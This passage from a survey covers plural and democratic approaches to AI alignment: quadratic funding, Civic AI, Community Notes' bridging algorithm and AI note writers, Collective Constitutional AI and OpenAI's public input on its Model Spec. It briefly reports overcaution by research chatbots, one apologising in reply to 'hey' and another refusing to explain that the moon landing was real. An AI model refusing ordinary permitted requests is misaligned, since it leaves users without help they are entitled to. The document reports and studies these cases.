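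The subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors, in which each pair adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ). The playground has 4,950 pairs, each adding $2, for a total of $9,900. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a partial fix that gives each pair a fixed budget to divide among the projects they both support, so two colluders can take no more than that budget. Someone with 100 fake accounts still controls 4,950 pairs, though, and the amount they can extract grows with the square of the number of accounts.

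Despite this weakness, platforms that use such formulas, including Gitcoin Grants, have channelled more than $100 million to open-source software. Weyl and Tang's book had also raised $332.84 there from 87 people by February 2024.

Weyl and Tang extend the idea to voting. Independent voters tend to cancel one another out, so a bloc of 10,000 people who always vote together has far more power than 10,000 who don't. Weyl and Tang would count a bloc of N such votes as √N, so 10,000 votes would count as 100. This departs from one person, one vote, because members of a church or a trade union would lose influence for agreeing with each other, even if each had thought the matter through alone.

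### Buterin's assessment

Buterin contributed to the book and is sympathetic to it, but he expresses several reservations in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). He thinks "the Plurality vibe" groups very different ideas together. For example, a person might want voting systems to account for social ties and still believe that great works come from a single author.

He also thinks *Plurality* aims too low in hoping for a 10% rise in economic output and two more decades of life. Buterin wants a future 10,000 times better than the present, and worries that the technology needed for it may not suit a plural society. If two companies grow at the same steady rate, a small lead stays small. If growth speeds up as a company gets bigger, the leader pulls further ahead until it dominates. He points out that the Industrial Revolution swept away guilds and extended family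 ties in this way, and that many people credit their loss with making modern growth possible.

Buterin answers that plurality has tools for sharing the gains, such as quadratic funding and partial ownership. In one version of partial ownership, owners state what their property is worth, pay tax on that amount and must sell to anyone who offers it. He thinks rules like these could let technology advance quickly without giving one group all the power. But somebody would have to impose them on the leading company before it became strong enough to refuse, and his essay does not explain who would.

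Buterin also complains that the book has no notion of better and worse ideas, only of getting more from combining diverse ones. This matters for questions with a right answer, such as whether an AI system is safe. He suggests adding prediction markets, where people bet on future events and those who are usually wrong lose money. Each person could get a subsidy to bet with, so that wealth would matter less.

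Plurality can also support opposite conclusions. It favours groups that bring something different to a society, but Buterin asks whether that means welcoming billionaires as a check on governments that think alike, or the reverse. He recommends treating plurality as a complement to other political philosophies and trying it first in social media, blockchain communities and local government.

### Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care

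Tang and Caroline Green, who studies social care at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have since applied plurality to AI systems. In *The 6-Pack of Care*, a podcast about their forthcoming book, Tang and Green (2025) begin with the harm caused when a machine maximises one outcome. A social media algorithm trained to keep people engaged shows them the posts that make them angriest, which meets its target but damages relations between its users. As an alternative, Tang and Green draw on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into phases, from noticing a need to responding to how the other person receives the help.

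Their six principles are attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. According to the project's website, Civic AI, the first four form a loop. Developers find out what the affected people need before choosing what to optimise (attentiveness), and commit to meeting some of those needs (responsibility). They then provide help that works and strengthens human relationships (competence), so an AI tutor that does a child's homework would fail this test. They change the system in response to the people who use it (responsiveness). Solidarity extends this process across organisations, with common rules that keep interacting AI systems accountable. Symbiosis keeps each system local and ready to be shut down.

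Green describes a home-care AI assistant that helped someone with their memory one day. On another day the person fell, and the assistant told a helper to call an ambulance, but none was available. Green also reports a fear that officials will cut a carer's visits from two a day to one because the home has an AI system. Standard tests of the assistant's answers might miss both problems.

Tang and Green call the kind of system they want a *kami*, after the spirits of particular places in Japanese tradition. Instead of one powerful system governing everyone, communities would have many small ones they could "own, inspect, correct, and switch off", in the project's words, quoted in The Living Library's *Civic AI*. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI*, a kami should put the health of a community's relationships above its own survival. AI safety researchers have a similar aim,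 called corrigibility, that a system should let people correct it or turn it off.

For a developer, this would mean publishing a pledge about what a system will and won't do. Many AI companies already publish a "model spec", a document describing how their models should behave. Tang wants a representative sample of the public to help write it, and wants the pledge to include deadlines, remedies and, if possible, independent oversight. Civic AI adds contracts with money held in escrow, so that breaking a promise costs money. Tang would also train models on the public's discussions, so that they can learn the reasons behind the rules. Green's work in British social care has already produced a pledge that technology companies are signing.

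The pledges bind only the developers who sign them, and a community that owns its kami may still depend on a distant company for the model inside it. A company racing to build superintelligence could ignore the scheme. The Institute for Ethics in AI reasonably presents the scheme as an addition to existing approaches to AI safety.

So far its supporters have relied mainly on Taiwan for evidence that it works. In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang said that scam advertisements impersonating real people had fallen by 94% within a year "because we gave people a voice". The fines and the real-name rule in Taiwan's anti-fraud law may explain much of the fall.

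## Bridging-based ranking and the search for agreement across divides

Polis finds agreement among people who choose to join a consultation. Bridging-based ranking applies a similar idea to what people read every day, ranking content by how much approval it gets from people who usually disagree. The largest working example is Community Notes, in which users of X write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. X now lets AI systems write notes too, and some AI safety strategists want to extend the idea to the whole internet.

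### What bridging means

Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". It applies the term to anything that directs people's attention, including social media feeds, tools like Polis and the facilitators of citizens' assemblies. These reward some behaviour with attention, so they can encourage people to reach across a divide or to widen it.

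Most feeds rank posts by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes and shares they are expected to attract. If people like you enjoyed a post, you will probably see it, whatever everyone else thought. Ovadya and Thorburn, like Tang and Green, object that this rewards divisive material. A bridging feed would rank a post that both sides like above one that delights one side and infuriates the other. A person could keep all their opinions and still learn that their opponents are less extreme than they had assumed, since the aim is not to make everyone believe the same things. Nobody yet knows how much engagement a platform would lose by ranking this way.

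Majority voting ignores who the voters are, so the larger or better organised camp wins. Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, started with a rule of this kind, under which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who built the rule's replacement at Twitter, acknowledge outside researchers' warnings that coordinated groups could abuse the original. Expert judgement avoids that problem, but there are too few professional fact-checkers to keep up with social media. Wojcik and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans said they expect fact-checkers to favour one side. In *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin praised the system for not relying on selected experts. Anyone can take part, download the data and run the open-source algorithm to check the result.

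### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software knows nothing about their politics and works out their viewpoints from the ratings alone, using this model:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous the rater is. The two factors place the rater and the note on a single line, which in practice runs roughly from the political left to the right. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the rater's generosity and viewpoint.

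The software adjusts all these numbers to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors (0.15 against 0.03), so if a shared viewpoint can explain why someone liked a note, the model uses that explanation first.

X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that excludes strongly partisan notes, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and anything between −0.08 and 0.40 "needs more ratings". The system X runs today combines several versions of this model with further checks, but all the versions place viewpoints on a single line, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) explain in *Two Fault Lines*.

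Suppose the global mean is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous, so their intercepts are 0. Raters in camp A have a factor of +1 and raters in camp B have a factor of −1. Three notes each receive 100 ratings:

| Note | Helpful ratings from camp A | Helpful ratings from camp B | Total helpful | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.50 | No |
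| One-sided | 100 of 100 | no ratings | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |
| Bridging | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 92% | 0.42 | 0.04 | Yes |

The old 84% rule would have shown all three notes. Under the new model, the partisan note's factor explains all of its ratings, which leaves no approval for the intercept to explain. The predicted rating is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for camp A and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for camp B.

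The bridging note's average rating was 0.96 in camp A and 0.88 in camp B. A factor raises the prediction for one camp by as much as it lowers it for the other, so it cannot make both high. The intercept captures the shared part of the ratings, which is the midpoint of the two averages minus the global mean, or 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42. The size of each camp hardly matters, so the five people in camp B who rejected the partisan note offset the 95 who liked it.

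Any intercept and factor that add up to 0.5 would fit the one-sided note's ratings perfectly, including an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0. The penalty is smallest when the factor makes up five-sixths of the total, so even unanimous support from one camp leaves the intercept far below 0.40.

The software then checks the raters. The 2022 version dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with authors of poorly rated notes, and fitted the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters.

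Some measures of bridging are simpler. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ranked statements by their lowest approval rate in any group. By that measure, the bridging note would score 0.88 and the partisan note 0. But this method, like Polis's group-informed consensus, requires sorting people into groups first, while the Community Notes model only places them along a line.

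### What the notes achieve

Twitter tested the model in a survey experiment in April 2022 with 15,935 users. Some saw misleading posts alone and others saw them with a note. Notes that scored well under the model made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post. In an earlier wave, notes chosen by models of this type reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In a later test on the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

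These results come from the company's own researchers, and they measure persuasion. A convincing but mistaken note would also reduce belief in a post. A study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines by Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% were entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), members of the Community Notes team, cite it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Good sources on vaccines are easy to find, so notes on a disputed election claim might be less accurate.

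The same paper cites independent studies of how posts spread. In one, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In another, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Truong and colleagues consider this evidence less settled, particularly for the first hours after a post appears and for posts by influential users.

Timing is a serious weakness of Community Notes. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published only 8.3% of proposed notes, and they took 26 hours on average to appear, after most of the post's eventual viewers had already seen it. One study that Truong and colleagues cite found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. The share of notes published also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. In November 2025, after criticism of these delays, X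 announced a pilot of a new way of combining ratings, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

Some of this is deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues explain that they set the bar high because showing a bad note would do more harm than failing to show a good one. Readers therefore have fairly good reason to trust the notes they see, but they cannot infer anything when a post has no note.

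### AI-written notes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025 and admitted the first in September. Developers can connect their own systems, which receive lists of posts that users have questioned and propose notes on them. A new AI writer must pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes before contributors see any of its work. X then limits how many notes it can submit based on how well raters receive its notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

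By June 2026, X's own AI writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones while using only 22% of all ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. It was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts that another writer also covered. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human ones. X published 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before the AI writers arrived. Miller and colleagues credit the AI writers for this growth, though a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes.

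In an independent test for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes received better ratings from people on the left, in the centre and on the right, although the advantage was smallest on the right. But X published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The most likely reason is timing. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones.

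In February 2026, X introduced "collaborative notes", which an AI system drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all 19,146 versions of these notes. Suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But collaborative notes were published less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, mainly because they received too few ratings.

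Because of that shortage, the system now relies partly on prediction. X's writer uses one model to predict which posts are likely to earn a published note and others to reject weak drafts. Once a note has three ratings, another model estimates its chances of being published and can delete it. People have the final say over what appears, but software increasingly selects the notes they rate. X also trained one of its writing models on notes that people had found helpful in the past. This may teach the model to be accurate or to copy the tone and style that win approval, and the ratings alone can't show which.

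### Community notes for everything

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) includes a proposal for "community notes for everything", a browser tool that would detect questionable claims on any website and display a small card with context and links to evidence. In principle, it would show only cards that a large consensus of readers would find helpful.

The main change in Forethought's design is that people rate a card after it is published, whereas on X they rate a note before. An AI system writes the card, and a classifier (a model trained to sort things into categories) predicts whether readers would approve. If it predicts approval, the card appears immediately. Readers can then rate it, and the classifier learns from their reactions as "ground truth".

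This would deal with the two worst problems of Community Notes. Corrections could appear while people were still reading the claim, and they could cover pages too obscure to attract ten raters. Forethought estimates that covering a short post would take about 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that AI models produce) and cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. Forethought expects the harder problems to be social, such as whether people would adopt the tool and trust good versions of it rather than distorted ones.

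Forethought hopes that correcting individual claims would also deter people from misleading others, since they would expect a visible correction whenever they did. It thinks a more honest society would more easily notice which actions risk catastrophe, and would make it harder for anyone to gain power through manipulation.

Replacing votes with predictions has drawbacks that the sketch does not discuss. The classifier would get reactions only to the cards it displayed, so if it wrongly predicted that readers would reject a card, the mistake would go uncorrected unless the designers showed some doubtful cards at random. Predictions from past reactions may also fail on new issues that divide people along unfamiliar lines, as many questions about advanced AI probably do.

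It is also unclear whose agreement counts as consensus. Forethought wants predictions to take account of who reads a given page. On a website whose readers nearly all belong to one camp, a card could please most of them without bridging a divide. To prevent this, the designers would have to require approval from people who rarely visit the site, and those people would have few chances to confirm or correct the prediction.

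### Whether agreement across camps signals truth

Both Community Notes and Forethought's sketch treat approval from opposing camps as a sign of accuracy. The reasoning is that partisans tend to make mistakes that favour their own side but are quick to spot false claims that flatter the other. A claim that both sides accept is therefore more likely to be true.

Ovadya and Thorburn do not need this argument, because their goal is understanding and trust. Wojcik and colleagues treat informing readers and appealing to a broad audience as separate goals, and look for an algorithm that achieves both. The argument also works only when the two sides' errors point in opposite directions.

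People on opposite political sides can share the same error. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors and patients blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until researchers in the 1980s found that a bacterium causes most of them. If Community Notes had existed in 1980, a note rejecting the bacterial theory could have won approval from both left and right. Shared errors like this are especially worrying for Forethought's purpose, because both political camps might underestimate the same danger from AI.

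The best reply is that raters consider evidence as well as their own opinions. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher when a note linked to an outside source. Notes on common false claims also tend to build on professional fact-checks. This makes a note about as reliable as the best sources available, which is a reasonable standard, though it means Community Notes relies on experts more than Buterin's praise implies. However, opinion-driven notes are disproportionately likely to be marked helpful, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025).

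Coordinated raters can exploit the rule by pretending to disagree. Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings and added "bad raters" who marked down notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. The filter meant to remove bad raters compares each person with the consensus, so it stopped working once there were enough bad raters to shift it.

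Something similar has happened on X on a much smaller scale. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a post that falsely claimed Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine. A note refuting it reached helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the post then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

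These cases are a reason for some caution about the simulation. Sabotaging the whole system would take thousands of people who consistently rated against their own judgement, and contributors need an established account and a verified phone number, but suppressing one note is far easier. Because X publishes the ratings, outsiders can at least look for signs of coordination, which they could not do if a private classifier made the decisions.

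Bridging-based ranking probably fails most often on true claims that one camp rejects. The partisan note in the example above would get the same score, and stay unpublished, even if it were entirely accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones look more credible, so a system that corrects only uncontroversial errors could make controversial ones more believable.

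Divides other than politics also matter. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two lines instead of one. The first ran from left to right. The second was largely independent of it, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. A conservative who trusts these institutions and one who doesn't may have the same position on X's single line. If they agree on a note despite this real disagreement, the model gives the note no credit for it.

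Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Adding a second line to the model wouldn't be enough to publish them, since their intercepts were low in both versions. X would also have to change the rule and decide whether people who distrust public health agencies should be able to block a note that relies on those agencies. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite another proposal, which would give more weight to raters with a record of reliability, whether or not they agree with the majority.

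## Alignment assemblies and public input into AI models

X uses agreement across political divides to decide which notes appear under a post. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and the AI company Anthropic used the same kind of agreement to write rules for a chatbot, and one of those rules later reached a commercial product. OpenAI and CIP have since tried other ways of giving the public a say in how AI models behave.

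### What counts as an alignment assembly

CIP's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, start from what they call the transformative technology trilemma. A society facing a powerful new technology wants progress, safety and public participation, but the usual strategies each sacrifice one of them. Letting companies race ahead sacrifices safety, handing control to a few experts sacrifices participation, and insisting on both caution and broad consent can halt progress. CIP argues that these trade-offs are so harsh partly because people have poor methods for making decisions together, and that better methods would soften them.

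The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) began its alignment assemblies in February 2023. In a review written nine months later, CIP explains that before each assembly, organisers decide what change they want, whom to convene, what questions to ask and which tools to use. They try to tie every assembly to a concrete decision, so they need a committed audience, meaning a company, ministry or other body that controls the decision and has agreed to take the results into account. The format can vary, and CIP has mixed online tools with face-to-face meetings.

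Some of the 2023 assemblies met this condition better than others, judging by the Collective Intelligence Project's list. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, asked how it should respond when companies train AI on work under those licences. Taiwan's digital ministry planned to use its results in policy over the following year. OpenAI's assembly ranked the AI risks that most concerned the US public, to inform model tests and release criteria. A pilot at the US-led Summit for Democracy only collected broad opinions about AI and democracy.

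### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a technique in which developers write principles (the "constitution") and an AI system uses them to judge answers. Anthropic's employees wrote the original principles. The experiment with CIP used the same technique with principles from the public.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools did not cover. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in unscreened pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. They argued that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But the screening questions asked whether people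 had recently discussed the subject with friends or family and read news about it, which is a higher bar than having heard of ChatGPT.

Participants voted on Polis, starting from 21 statements that the organisers had written, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's principles. Each person had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

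Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, one about twice the size of the other. The organisers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, the product of the two groups' agreement rates, and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723, which corresponds, for example, to about 85% agreement in both groups, or 95% in one and 76% in the other.

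*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the scores protected the smaller group but could not protect minorities within a group. If 5% of participants opposed a statement and all of them belonged to the smaller group, they would make up about 14% of it. If everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.86 and pass easily.

The organisers then merged similar statements, so an idea that many people had submitted counted only once. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, says the team was not sure it had struck the right balance. The organisers also reworded the statements as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The participants never voted on the finished text.

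About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's concentrated on behaviour to avoid.

Participants agreed about most things, but the selection method favoured statements that were easy to agree with. One statement was that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the public constitution did not settle which should come first. It also gave no guidance on conflicts between its principles, which left the choice to the model.

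A model produced two answers to each of many prompts, and a grader model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The team used those choices to train a third model, which rewarded the chatbot for similar answers. Early versions of the chatbot overemphasised harmlessness, and one responded to "hey" by apologising for its earlier harmful replies. The team corrected this by giving harmlessness less weight.

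The team trained two small models in the same way on the same data, one with the public constitution and one with Anthropic's. It also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size, to check that the training had worked.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
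| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The Elo scores come from people who compared the models' answers side by side. Anthropic first reported no significant difference on either score. Huang and colleagues later described the difference in harmlessness as barely significant, but the gap is small, at 22 points. On the usual Elo scale, that means raters preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time.

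The models differed most clearly in social bias. The researchers asked them questions that the accompanying text did not answer, such as whether an old or a young person had struggled with a phone, and measured how often each model relied on a stereotype. The public model was less biased than its counterpart on all nine social dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small". The public model also explained why the moon landing was real, whereas its counterpart refused to answer.

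Landemore reads the result as evidence that public input can make a model better. The experiment shows only that the content of the constitution made a difference, because Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves. But they had not, which supports the democrats' claim that outsiders notice what insiders miss. The team did not measure how faithfully either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for any particular principle.

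### From the experiment to Claude

Both models were for research. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the project to train a model it released. Anthropic added the clause, which encouraged respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the Claude 3 models in 2024.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with an 84-page document that explains the reasons behind them. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had openly acknowledged that this was not a constitution "flowing from the governed". Anthropic says it will probably consult outside experts on future versions.

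Anthropic tested a method for public input in 2023, and in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. This makes Landemore's complaint that users had no part in writing Claude's constitution harder to dismiss. She argues that the proof of concept exists but the will to use it is missing.

Polis produces short, separate statements, which suited a list of rules. Anthropic now wants a connected argument that helps a model judge new situations, and ranking sentences cannot produce one. The public could still comment on drafts, choose between competing versions or settle particular disputes.

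### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

OpenAI began by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to test a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The grants covered only model behaviour, although OpenAI acknowledged that issues such as economic impact might also benefit from democratic oversight (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

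The teams produced methods and some evidence about them. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that people trusted a process more when it combined AI with steps such as expert editing or a final vote, according to Rappler. Taking part also made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI. The grants did not directly change any deployed model, but OpenAI later set up a Collective Alignment team. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

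The team's later work dealt with the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

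OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weak evidence that people agree with the Spec itself, because the model may have matched their rankings partly as a result of its earlier training on human preference data.

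OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the researcher could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

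OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or for practical reasons. OpenAI argues, fairly, that it should not simply adopt the crowd's preferences because someone judging a single answer cannot see what happens when a model gives similar answers to millions of people, for example in targeted political persuasion. But OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also announced changes to the Spec without measuring how they affected a released model.

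### Global Dialogues

CIP's Global Dialogues regularly consult the public about AI. In each round, about 1,000 people from many countries answer open questions online and vote on one another's answers. Repeated rounds can show how opinions change, which a single assembly cannot do. The sample from each country is small, since 1,000 people spread over 70 countries would average about 14 per country.

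The dialogues do not depend on a particular company having promised to listen, so CIP can ask about whatever it considers important. However, this also means that no company is committed to considering the results, and it is hard to trace any change in a deployed model to them. CIP's own tests of AI models, with criteria that the public helps to set, might make up for some of this, because a company that cared about its score would have a reason to respond even if it had never agreed to.

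### How much power participants had

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, for how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to processes like these. For example, a company might need rules on how far its AI may try to persuade people. At level 0, the company writes them alone. At level 1, a public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. At level 2, the public process writes the rules, and the company must apply them unless it changes or vetoes them through a procedure fixed in advance.

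At level 3 the company gives up its veto, except where a rule proves infeasible. At level 4 a binding process also starts automatically, for instance before each new model release. At level 5 the public bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI between levels 0 and 1. They say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set criteria beforehand for accepting or rejecting the results, and level 3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the results. The other grades below apply Ovadya and colleagues' definitions.

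| Process | What happened to the results | Effect on a deployed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic trained a research model on them | One principle, on disability rights | 0 to 1 |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI studied the methods | None directly | No decision to grade |
| Public input on the Model Spec | OpenAI adopted some proposals | Changes to the Spec that guides training | 1 |
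| Global Dialogues | CIP reports them publicly | Hard to trace | 1 at most |
| Claude's 2026 constitution | No public process | The whole document | 0 |

A higher level is not always better, because a binding process can commit an organisation to a bad decision if the participants are unrepresentative or badly informed. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to bind itself and the public's trust. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

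They see the strongest case for sharing power where a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and where the effects are large enough to make sharing power worthwhile. The default behaviour of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users plausibly qualifies. So does a company's choice of how much danger it will tolerate before releasing a model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI put that choice to a binding public vote in these projects.

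### The charge of publicity

Critics suspect that companies consult the public mainly to look good. VentureBeat asked in a 2024 headline whether OpenAI's democratic project was "more than PR". The company chooses the subject and decides what to do with the answers, and it can claim public support whatever it decides. Companies also have a commercial motive. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, recommends public involvement partly because it would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Rose, who works on AI at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this would benefit everyone. However, a company could get the same benefit from a consultation that changed nothing.

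The choice of topic can matter more than the voting. In the assembly with OpenAI, CIP rephrased or deleted some statements that it could not act on, giving as an example a demand that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Nobody can train a chatbot to satisfy that demand, but it is a clear opinion about AI policy. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that work on model behaviour could distract people from decisions about how AI companies are run.

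CIP concedes much of this. In its review, it says that most processes, including its own, are "advisory" and create little accountability. But it argues that establishing the habit of asking the public matters at least as much as waiting for a perfect method, and that it can add power and complexity later. Ovadya and colleagues add that organisations that take on too much at once can fail, and that a public scale lets critics show when a company exaggerates how democratic it is. Landemore has used the 2023 experiment in this way, citing Anthropic's success with it to criticise the company's later conduct.

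If CIP is right, companies should give participants more power as their methods improve. Three years on, the evidence that they are doing so is mixed. OpenAI first funded other people's experiments and later changed its own rules in response to public input. Anthropic ran a public experiment but later wrote a constitution without one. No company has yet bound itself to accept the results of public input.

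Some reformers now want to take the decision away from the companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a more limited body, a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions, and an AI company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

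Frazier's council would have real power over government purchasing, and companies would find it expensive to ignore. But its members would choose from documents submitted by AI companies, research groups or petitioners with 100,000 signatures. They could amend a text only when a new council took over, or earlier if a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reconvened them because advances in AI had made the text outdated. If nobody who submitted a document had thought of a principle, as Anthropic had not thought of disability in 2023, the council could add it only at one of those times.

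## Moral graphs and full-stack alignment

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public to vote on statements or to rank a chatbot's answers. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit that won one of OpenAI's 2023 grants, thinks both methods collect the wrong information. It tries to record the values behind people's opinions and find out which of those values people consider wisest. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that about five people work full-time on this approach.

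### The case against preferences, rules and slogans

Developers usually train chatbots by having people compare several answers and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a preference shows what someone chose but not why. A person who puts work before friends looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or under pressure from their family.

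Economists and philosophers made similar complaints long before chatbots existed. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026), a research centre in Munich, mentions two, that people may prefer something because they are misinformed and that people with few options may adapt their wishes to what they can get. Some economists try to correct the data by ignoring, for example, choices people make under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide which conditions invalidate a choice, and that nobody can decide this from the preferences alone.

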